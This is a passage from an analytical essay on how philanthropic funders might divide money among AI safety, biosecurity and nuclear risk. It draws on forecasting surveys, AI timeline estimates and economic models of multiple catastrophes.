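Coefficient Giving offers reasons for the range but no calculation, and it makes the claim in an appeal to people who might give $250,000 a year or more. It has an interest in attracting them, although it also knows best which of its recommendations go unfunded. The figure is more than a year old. Coefficient's AI giving has since roughly tripled, which would raise the multiple if the marginal Good Ventures grant got worse. But new donors may have taken the best outside opportunities, which would lower it. In 2025, Coefficient already directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures,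 across all its causes.

The claim is a strong reason for an outside donor who has already chosen AI safety to look for grants that Good Ventures can't or won't make. It is weaker evidence for choosing AI safety over biosecurity, because biosecurity may have similar funding gaps. If Coefficient's last dollar does equal good in both fields, a donor could do 2 to 5 times better than that in AI safety, but might do just as well by funding biosecurity work that Good Ventures turns down.

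### What the money would otherwise have done

The same reasoning applies to anyone who starts a charity or tries to influence a funder. To argue that counterfactuals should weigh more than overall cost-effectiveness, abrahamrowe compared two donors. One adviser persuades a careful donor to move $1 million from a project that does 95 units of good per dollar to one that does 105. Another persuades an ordinary foundation to move $1 million from something useless to something that does 10 units per dollar. Each adviser has added 10 million units, although the careful donor's new project does more than ten times as much good per dollar as the foundation's.

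A grant from Coefficient to an AI safety charity may add much less good than the charity's own results suggest. If the charity does 105 units of good per dollar and Coefficient's next-best grant would do 95, the charity adds 10 units for every Coefficient dollar it spends. It would add all 105 if the dollar came from a donor who would otherwise have done nothing useful with it. The 10-unit figure assumes that Coefficient is short of money. If a shortage of staff would have left the dollar unspent for another year, the charity adds more, but its grant uses staff time that another applicant needed.

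Caroline Mills, a reader with ten years' experience in fundraising, objected that ordinary foundations are very hard to persuade because they give for personal and institutional reasons that outsiders can rarely change. In the example, a 50% chance of persuading the careful donor is worth 5 million units, while a 5% chance of persuading the ordinary foundation is worth 500,000. abrahamrowe also accepts that the argument weakens if the best projects differ hugely in value, because moving money from 95 units to 950 is worth far more than moving it from 0 to 10. Some AI safety funders think a few grants produce most of the good, so in their case project quality matters more.

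When a charity funded by a New York arts foundation hires a skilled researcher, it takes no money from other AI safety funders, but it may leave a better project short of a researcher. abrahamrowe calls this objection fairly strong and thinks the original argument applies mainly to donor advisers and charity evaluators. In a field where people are scarcer than money, a funder should probably worry more about whom its grantees hire than about who else funds them.

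Donors can also adjust for other funders within AI safety. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* (2026) argues that individuals should fund lobbying rather than research, because big funders already give research organisations tens of millions of dollars each. American law makes it hard for most foundations to fund unlimited lobbying, and donors get no tax deduction for gifts to the groups that do it. In the post's example, a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a research charity, which costs the donor $658,750 after federal tax. The same sacrifice buys only $658,750 of lobbying, so a dollar of lobbying has to do at least 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research to be the better choice.

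The post doesn't show that lobbying meets that test. It contrasts more than $30 million in research grants with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. This is evidence that lobbying is neglected, but it doesn't show what another $310,000 would achieve. One reader pointed out that Coefficient had made more AI policy grants than the post counted, and another said that several advocacy charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts were also short of money. One large donor can also close a funding gap quickly. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for safety legislation, which is about 65 times what the Action Fund had spent on lobbying in a year.

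Funders have to account for future gifts as well as present ones. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions* reported in 2026 that Anthropic had offered current and former staff their first chance to sell shares, up to a total of $6 billion. If their donations raised AI safety's annual budget from $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion, an extra dollar there would do half as much good as before under logarithmic returns, or 87% as much if total benefit is proportional to spending to the power of 0.8. A foundation planning a five-year programme in AI safety should therefore start with the grants these donors would be unwilling to make.

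## How large and how near each risk is

Weights such as 10, 3 and 1 for AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk only illustrate the arithmetic. A funder could base real weights on the many published estimates, but these cover different events and periods. For example, the funder can't rank a 5% chance that nuclear weapons kill 10 million people by 2045 against a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 without deciding which outcome it most wants to prevent.

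### Ord's figures and the 2022 tournament

Many discussions start from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his own estimates of the existential risk from each danger over about a century.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put related questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. 89 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other relevant subjects. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed groups, and finally read what other groups had argued. They could revise their forecasts after each stage. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions whose answers would be known by 2030.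 For later dates, it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, set the superforecasters' medians beside Ord's figures.

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
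| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |

"Extinction" here includes a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The pathogen figures come from a separate survey run after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Ord rates the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters rate it at about 5 times. This clearly conflicts with Hadshar's statement that they agree on the ratios between the risks.

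The experts were more pessimistic. AI specialists put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the chance of extinction at 3%. Nuclear specialists gave 8% and 0.55% for the same outcomes from nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. The groups were small, with about 30 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists, and each judged its own subject, so part of the difference between 12% and 8% may come from who chose to work in each field.

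*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters and the experts argued for four months without either group materially changing the other's views. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to the idea that the world could end.

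### Mass death and extinction give different rankings

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Many participants doubted that a nuclear war could kill everyone, because the missiles would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and few would be aimed at Pacific islands or Arctic tundra. Whether people in such places survived would depend largely on nuclear winter, the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight, and participants disagreed widely about how bad it would be. An AI system hostile to people might keep looking for survivors, although some participants thought it would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill people in remote places.

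The estimated risk from engineered pathogens depends heavily on the death toll used as the threshold. In the main tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. In the later survey, the figure was 0.8% for killing a tenth of humanity and 0.01% for causing extinction.

These differences greatly affect how a budget should be split. Suppose returns are logarithmic and the three risks are equally easy to reduce. Based on the superforecasters' extinction figures, AI should then get 82% of all the money in the three fields and nuclear risk 16%. Based on their mass-death figures, AI should get 31% and nuclear risk 58%.

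Whether a funder believes the experts or the superforecasters matters less for extinction. The experts' extinction figures are seven or eight times the superforecasters' for both AI and nuclear weapons, so both groups consider AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Averaging the two groups' figures gives the same ratio. For mass death, the averages are close, at about 7% for AI and 6% for nuclear weapons.

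### Estimates since the tournament

The newer figures below come from four surveys: *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

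| Event | Period | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | AI experts, 2026 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | By 2045 | 110 nuclear experts | 5% |
| The same | By 2045 | 41 superforecasters | 1% |
| People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000, by accident or on purpose | In 2028 | 46 biology and biosecurity experts, 2025 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a test |
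| The same, or an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage | In 2028 | 65 superforecasters and experts, after a laboratory trial of AI | 0.2% |

In the AI survey, "slow" progress means AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and "rapid" progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, but only about 30% in the slow one. A funder who expects slow progress could therefore accept these figures and still think most of the risk comes from sources other than AI.

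In an earlier survey, the experts predicted on average that 23% of the panel would pick "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. They did not directly estimate how likely the rapid world is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew a complaint because the institute had reported the 23% as a probability, and the institute corrected the wording. If a funder uses 23% as a probability anyway and treats every other world as slow, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 comes to about 4%. Including worlds between slow and rapid would raise that somewhat.

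The nuclear surveys are hard to reconcile. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, by 2050. In the 2024 study, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of at least 10 million deaths by 2045. The five-year difference can't explain why the far milder event got a lower probability. Either the forecasters or the questions differed enough to change the answers, so a funder shouldn't put much weight on a twofold gap between the estimates for two risks.

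Nuclear risk may also have changed since 2024. The experts then gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and the median expert thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. In late 2025, the Atlantic Council surveyed nearly 450 strategists for *Global Foresight 2036*, and they pointed to possible futures including a war over Taiwan and more countries with nuclear weapons.

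Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated what AI can do in biology. Most of those in the 2025 survey thought AI would need until after 2030 to match the virologists on the test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The nonprofit Active Site later gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to finish. After seeing the results, forecasters cut their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much current ones could help.

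### How soon AI might arrive

In 2022, superforecasters saw nuclear war as a nearer danger than AI, giving it a 0.5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 and AI a 0.01% chance. AI experts surveyed in 2026 put the chance of AI doing so by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

In spring 2026 the same panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Together these answers imply about a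 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. AI that takes over much of AI research could come well before AI that outperforms professionals at nearly all office work, so a funder shouldn't treat 2050 as the date when AI becomes dangerous.

The panel may also be underestimating the speed of AI progress. Its experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

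Forecasters have also raised their expectations of AI's impact. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as credit cards have. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people nine months later, they most often compared it to electricity. The median superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert expects this by 2030.

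But success on tests doesn't guarantee success at practical work. OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists on a test, yet AI models from about the same time gave novices in Active Site's study no detectable help in the laboratory. According to Hadshar, some participants in the 2022 tournament also doubted that larger models would keep improving without new breakthroughs, and pointed out that past forecasts of advanced AI had been poor.

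A funder has good reason to plan for transformative AI within five years, and no good reason to plan only for that.

### What pays off in three years and what needs ten

In biosecurity, funders get results fastest by buying things that already exist. A foundation can stockpile respirators, pay for software that screens DNA orders, or sequence sewage from more cities, and have some protection in place within three years. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses has to go through research, trials and manufacturing, which could easily take ten years. Cleaner air in most public buildings would probably take as long, since it depends on building standards and on owners replacing equipment.

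Nuclear work also includes faster and slower measures. Governments could decide within three years to set up a secure crisis communications network between leaders or to carry out failsafe reviews. In these reviews, each nuclear state looks for ways its weapons might be used by accident and plans how to prevent them. Treaties that cut arsenals take years to negotiate, and dismantling the weapons takes years more. Training a new generation of arms control specialists is also slow.

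Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is the same every year until 2045. A measure that starts working in 2029 gives 16 years of protection, and one that starts in 2036 gives nine. If transformative AI arrives in 2032 and makes both irrelevant, the first still gives three years and the second gives none. A funder who expects transformative AI soon should therefore favour biosecurity and nuclear projects that take effect quickly, rather than reject either field as a whole.

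### The sceptics' case

Sceptics object that estimates of AI risk rest on much weaker evidence than those for pandemics or war. Pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, and nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities. No AI system is known to have done anything comparable, and several of the steps by which today's models might lead to the fall of civilisation are supported only by argument.

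The estimates are also fragile. A reader of the tournament report noticed that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested that. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

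One reply is that history is a poor guide to the other risks as well. No engineered pathogen has killed 1% of humanity, and no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Most tournament participants who looked for a historical rate of nuclear catastrophe chose zero, and one team found that a different choice of rate could change the answer tenfold or more. Nobody has tested the models of nuclear winter. The sceptics are right about mass death, because people at least understand how bombs and viruses kill, but their point is weaker for extinction, where all three estimates depend mainly on argument.

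Another reply is that many sceptics mostly dispute the timing of the risk. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or very doubtful of the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each participant spent 50 to 100 hours on the project, but their views barely changed. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

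Waiting for better evidence may not help a funder much. The most informative question the groups could find is due to be answered by 2030, but the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them by only about one percentage point.

Weak evidence alone doesn't justify a low estimate, because the highest plausible figure largely determines the average, as in Hellman's range for nuclear war. A funder should give the high AI estimates less weight only if it has reason to think the people who made them are biased. One such reason is that the tournament drew many of its experts from the effective altruism movement.

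### The size of a risk and what money can change

A large risk is a poor choice for funding if nothing can reduce it. The nuclear study is unusual because Williams and colleagues also asked what policies would achieve and how much spending $500 million would raise the chance that governments adopt them. The calculation below uses the median estimates for failsafe reviews.

| | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
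|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Share of that risk the reviews would remove | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption without and with $500 million | 15%, 30% | 7%, 10% |
| Fall in risk that the money buys | 0.15 percentage points | 0.003 percentage points |
| Cost per expected life saved, at 10 million deaths | $33,000 | $1.7 million |

The two groups differ fivefold on the size of the risk but fiftyfold on the value of the grant, so a funder that looked only at the first row would miss most of the disagreement. The costs per life are rough because they come from multiplying medians, and the real costs would be lower because 10 million deaths is the minimum that counts.

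The AI forecasts come with no comparable estimate of what $500 million would buy. The closest evidence is how the tournament's participants said they would spend money. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000, although the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity. But when the superforecasters were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, they put nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. That was in 2022, and AI safety has far more money now.

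### Why AI might come first only within a range of credences

Some people in the effective altruism movement argue that AI deserves top priority only if the chance of disaster is neither very low nor very high. They reason that a tiny risk leaves little to reduce, and that there is little hope of preventing a nearly certain disaster, so the money would do more good elsewhere.

A simple model shows how wide the range might be. Suppose a programme halves the odds of an AI catastrophe, so that odds of 1:1 become 1:2. If the probability was p before the programme, it falls by p(1 − p)/(2 − p).

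| Chance of catastrophe before | Chance after | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

If the best other use of the money does as much good as cutting the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, funding AI safety is the better choice when that chance is between about 2% and 99%. If the other use does as much good as a five-point cut, the range narrows to between about 11% and 94%.

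The lower limit matters more in practice. The 2% that AI experts gave for a slow-progress world is right at the limit in the first case and well below it in the second. The upper limit affects few funders, and it does little to strengthen the case for biosecurity or nuclear work, because a near-certain AI disaster also reduces the value of preventing later pandemics and wars. It mainly favours work that helps people soon, such as malaria prevention. Someone may also be 99% sure of disaster only because they expect companies to keep building more powerful AI. If they think a political campaign has a one in ten chance of stopping that, the model badly understates what their money could do, and they should still spend it on AI.

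## How reducing one risk changes the value of reducing another

The value of preventing a pandemic depends partly on what else might go wrong. Prevention can be worth more to people if another danger would leave them poorer, but it is worth less if another danger would kill everyone. Funders usually leave out these effects because they estimate what a grant achieves one risk at a time.

### Catastrophes that make people poorer

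Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, ask which catastrophes a society should pay to prevent when it faces several. Their simplest example has two periods and two catastrophes. Each catastrophe is certain to halve consumption in the second period unless society prevents it, and preventing it costs a fixed share of consumption in both periods. Welfare is

−(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later)

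The result is always negative, and closer to zero is better. Under the formula, each dollar matters much more to a poor society than to a rich one.

Suppose consumption starts at 1, each of two catastrophes would halve later consumption, and welfare is the sum of −1/consumption now and later. If society does nothing, it consumes 1 now and 0.25 later, so welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe, because consuming 0.6 now and 0.3 later also gives −5. It would give up as much as 60% to prevent both, less than twice 40%, because each further sacrifice hurts more as people get poorer.

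Now let each catastrophe cost 35% of consumption to prevent.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either of the two identical catastrophes looks worthwhile, since it costs 35% of consumption and is worth 40%. But once society has prevented one, it would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs. Society should therefore prevent exactly one.

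The second catastrophe also makes the first more worth preventing, because a loss hurts more when another disaster has already made people poor. If only one of them existed, society would pay 33% to prevent it instead of 40%.

Sometimes a society should even choose not to prevent the worst catastrophe. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, preventing the worst of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while preventing either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. The last column below converts their scores into the permanent rise in consumption that would do as much good.

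| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption left after paying | Equivalent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| One lesser | 80% | 28% |
| The worst | 67% | 33% |
| All three | 43% | 37% |
| The worst and one lesser | 53% | 39% |
| Both lesser | 64% | 41% |

If a society facing three possible catastrophes could prevent only one, it should choose the worst. But preventing the two lesser ones together costs 36% of consumption, only slightly more than preventing the worst alone, and does more good. A government that started with the worst catastrophe and worked down the list would miss the best combination.

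These results require relative risk aversion above 1, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of their next dollar, and at 2, the figure in both examples, it cuts that value to a quarter. At exactly 1, society should prevent every catastrophe for which the benefit of prevention exceeds the cost.

The projects must also be large compared with the economy, either individually or together. If preventing each of many small catastrophes costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, a society with risk aversion of 2 should prevent 17 of them, and one with risk aversion of 4 should prevent only 6.

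Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers, not including AI, using numbers they call rough. With risk aversion of 2, society should prevent a viral pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With risk aversion of 4, it should still prevent the pandemic, and should now prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, even though preventing bioterrorism is worth 7.9% of consumption and costs 3%.

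Tsur and Zemel's *Coping with Multiple Catastrophic Threats* extends the analysis to protection that builds up gradually. In their version, other threats can raise or lower the benefit of preventing one catastrophe, depending on the details.

This problem probably doesn't apply to a philanthropic grant. A $1 billion grant for AI safety is less than 0.01% of annual US consumption, so it doesn't make anyone noticeably poorer and barely changes the value of pandemic prevention. The equal-margins rule already accounts for the foundation having less money left.

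The problem returns when a small grant is meant to bring about a very expensive policy. If a $5 million campaign for a long halt to AI development succeeds, society might give up years of economic growth. Anyone judging the campaign should count that cost together with the cost of other large programmes society is paying for.

### Catastrophes that kill some people

Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into lost consumption in their 2015 paper, but model deaths directly in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020). They start from what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying, which implies that a life is worth about seven times a person's lifetime consumption. With risk aversion of 2, a pandemic that kills 5% of the population does as much harm in this model as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

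They also find that the threat of economic crashes makes preventing pandemics more valuable. If a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and typically kills about 4% of people, a society with risk aversion of 3 would pay around 10% of its consumption to eliminate pandemics, but only about 6% if there were no threat of crashes.

The 10% figure depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Martin and Pindyck point out that the value they use implies the American population is worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times what the American economy is expected to produce over the next 40 years. If a life is worth three times lifetime consumption instead of seven, society would pay roughly half as much to end pandemics. Their 2015 formula for choosing the best combination of projects also doesn't work when catastrophes kill people, so a government would have to calculate welfare separately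 for every combination.

### Dangers that could each cause extinction

In both of Martin and Pindyck's models, every catastrophe leaves survivors who can suffer from the next one. When the risk is extinction, a second danger has the opposite effect and makes reducing the first less valuable, because preventing a pandemic does nothing for humanity's long-term survival if AI kills everyone anyway.

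To survive, humanity has to get through every risk. If AI and pandemics are independent risks, the chance of surviving both is

(1 − AI risk) × (1 − pandemic risk)

The table shows how much cutting either risk by one percentage point adds to that chance when the pandemic risk is 3%. The 3% figure is close to Ord's estimate and far above the superforecasters'.

| AI risk | Gain from a one-point cut in AI risk | Gain from a one-point cut in pandemic risk | Advantage of AI work |
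|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 points | 0.9 points | 1.08 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.97 points | 0.5 points | 1.94 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.97 points | 0.1 points | 9.7 to 1 |

Even if the risk from AI is 50%, reducing it by one percentage point is therefore worth slightly less than twice as much as reducing pandemic risk by one point. A funder who accepts that estimate should still choose biosecurity if the same money would take twice as many points off the pandemic risk. The advantage of AI work becomes very large only for people who think an AI catastrophe is nearly certain.

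This effect is separate from the argument that AI deserves more money because it is the larger risk. Halving a 50% risk removes 25 percentage points, while halving a 3% risk removes 1.5. If a funder expects equal spending to cut both risks by the same proportion, the size of the risks matters far more than the way they multiply.

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out the best way to divide a budget among several existential risks, assuming that each dollar spent on a given risk adds a fixed amount to the chance of surviving it. For each risk, the funder divides the current chance of survival by the amount a dollar would add, and spends first where the result is lowest. For example, if humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40%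 to 80%. The first raises the chance of surviving both from 1.6% to 3.6%, and the second raises it only to 3.2%.

This interaction matters much less when the risks are small. When a reader raised this point, Elga agreed that the difference is modest if humanity has at least a 90% chance of surviving each danger. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, a small increase in the first is worth 10% more than an equal increase in the second. If they are 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. A funder who puts every risk at 10% or less can simply add up the percentage points of risk that each grant removes.

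Elga and colleagues also tested whether people divide money well. In their first experiment, 783 Americans each divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three existential risks, in six cases. On average they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to projects against the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. This is some evidence that funders' instincts lead them to diversify too much. But the cases included risks as high as 99%, and returns to each project never diminished. Returns to real projects do diminish, which would justify a more even split.

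Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, instead of a list of projects with each one's risk reduction per dollar. A foundation could do this in an afternoon, though it would still have to guess most of the numbers.

### How success on AI affects biosecurity

The same formula implies that progress on AI safety makes biosecurity work more valuable. If AI risk falls from 50% to 10%, a one-point cut in pandemic risk adds 0.9 points to humanity's chance of survival instead of 0.5, which is 80% more. Progress on biosecurity raises the value of AI safety work much less. Removing the whole 3% pandemic risk would raise the value of a one-point cut in AI risk from 0.97 points to 1.

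Economists have found a similar pattern in health. Saving a child from measles with a vaccine does less good if the child is likely to die of malaria the next year. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* that judging a health programme only by its effect on the target disease may greatly underestimate its benefits. But Chang shows that some health investments can become substitutes, so that more of one reduces the value of another.

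AI safety and biosecurity may also be substitutes, because a controllable AI system might stop pandemics. In the example above, success on AI raises the value of biosecurity work from 0.5 to 0.9 only if that work remains just as useful afterwards. If AI makes more than about 44% of it unnecessary, success on AI lowers the value of biosecurity work below 0.5. Good news about alignment can therefore be a reason to give biosecurity more money or less, depending on how much biosecurity work the funder expects AI to replace.

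### Which danger comes first

The order in which two dangers arrive changes the forecast chance that each causes extinction, but not humanity's chance of surviving both. For example, AI might pose a 50% risk of extinction and pandemics a 3% risk, each assuming that the other hasn't already killed everyone. If the pandemic danger comes first, the chance of extinction is 3% from pandemics and 48.5% from AI. If the AI danger comes first, the chance is 50% from AI and 1.5% from pandemics.

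A low forecast for pandemics may therefore partly reflect a belief that AI will kill everyone first. A funder who halves the 1.5% to allow for AI then counts the same effect twice. Before multiplying published estimates together, the funder should find out whether forecasters estimated the chance that a pandemic will cause extinction, or the chance that it would if nothing else did so first.

The order in which catastrophes would occur also matters to a funder who cares about the people alive today. Preventing extinction by a pandemic in 2030 gives eight billion people ten more years of life, even if AI kills everyone in 2040. Cutting the pandemic risk by one percentage point would then save 800 million years of life on average. A funder who cares only about humanity's long-term survival would give those years no value.

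Clancy describes a "time of perils" that begins when advances in biology let more people design dangerous viruses. If AI can remove that threat, slowing the spread of the dangerous techniques by a few years might prevent some attacks altogether. For example, if the danger began in 2030 at 0.5% a year and AI ended it in 2036, delaying its start by two years would remove about a third of the risk. If nothing ended the danger before 2100, the same delay would remove only two of 70 years of exposure.

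A pandemic or war that leaves most people alive could still change the risk from AI. Governments fighting a war might give AI systems control of weapons before anyone knew how to make them safe. If there is a 10% chance of a great-power war before transformative AI, and such a war would double the AI risk from 10% to 20%, the possibility of war adds one percentage point to the extinction risk, even if the war couldn't kill everyone. A war might also lower the AI risk by destroying chip factories and giving safety researchers another decade. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger, so a funder shouldn't rely heavily on either.

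### Causes that several risks share

The formula for surviving both risks assumes they are independent, but some conditions make several catastrophes more likely at once. *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (Sepasspour, 2023) names geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological progress as common drivers. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) lists ten hazards that could escalate worldwide. It treats AI and climate change separately from these, as processes that can create other hazards or make them worse.

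Consider a world in which hostility and cooperation between the great powers are equally likely. These numbers are invented.

| | Hostility | Cooperation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk from AI | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction risk from nuclear war | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of surviving both | 80.8% | 94.1% | 87.4% |

The shared cause hardly changes the total risk, since the chance of survival would be 87.3% if the 10% and 3% risks were independent. But it greatly changes the value of work on that cause. Diplomacy that cut the chance of hostility from 50% to 40% would lower the nuclear risk by 0.4 percentage points and the AI risk by one point, raising the overall chance of survival by about 1.3 points. A nuclear programme that counted only the reduction in nuclear risk would miss more than two-thirds of the benefit.

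Martin and Pindyck handle shared solutions similarly. If one policy would prevent both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, they treat the two as a single catastrophe whose frequency is the sum of the two frequencies, so the policy's estimated benefit includes preventing both.

A major cause of risk can still be very hard to change. Governments spend far more on foreign policy than any foundation could, and a ten-point fall in the chance of great-power hostility is a lot to expect from philanthropy. If the same money could achieve only a one-point fall, the benefit would be 0.13 points, and direct work on AI or nuclear weapons might easily do better. Two of Sepasspour's other drivers, economic growth and technological progress, also do a great deal of good, so a funder can't simply try to reduce them.

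### Extinction risk and impatience

A high risk of extinction may also make people less willing to pay for prevention. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) attributes this to people caring less about benefits they may not survive to enjoy. Someone who cares about their descendants can partly make up for their own death by having children, but not for human extinction.

With a stable population and no other reason for impatience, a family that values all its generations equally gives a benefit t years away a weight of

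(1 − yearly extinction risk)^t

A benefit 30 years away keeps 97% of its weight if the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, but only 55% if the risk is 2%. People who believe extinction is likely therefore have less reason to pay for anything that takes decades to work, including measures to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why societies spend so little on addressing the risks from pandemics, climate change and AI.

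They allow an exception for measures that people expect to work. People who believe that pausing dangerous AI development would lower the risk can both support a pause and become more patient. This exception covers much of what safety funders hope to do, though even a measure that is sure to work can be worth less in a more dangerous world. At a constant risk of 2% a year, humanity can expect to last about 50 years, so a one-time cut of one percentage point is worth about half a year of survival. At 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 years, and the same cut is worth about ten years.

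But this applies only if the danger is permanent. If the risk is 2% a year for a decade and 0.1% a year after that, humanity can expect to survive about 826 years, and cutting this year's risk by one percentage point adds more than eight years. A funder who thinks AI will be most dangerous over the next decade, and that the world will be much safer if people get through it, therefore has a strong reason to pay for prevention now.

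Growiec and Prettner argue from theory and don't test how voters or governments react to warnings about extinction. Funders who pay for public campaigns could test this cheaply by warning one group of people about the risk, giving another group the same warning along with a specific measure that would reduce it, and comparing how much each group is willing to pay for prevention.

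## Funding sources and research bets that can fail together

Hostility between the great powers can raise the risks from AI and nuclear weapons at the same time. Grants can also fail together. Several research projects may rest on one false assumption, several donors may lose their money in the same crash, and several funders may reject the same good idea because they think alike. A funder that treats these correlated bets as independent will overestimate how safe its plans are.

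### Research that rests on one assumption

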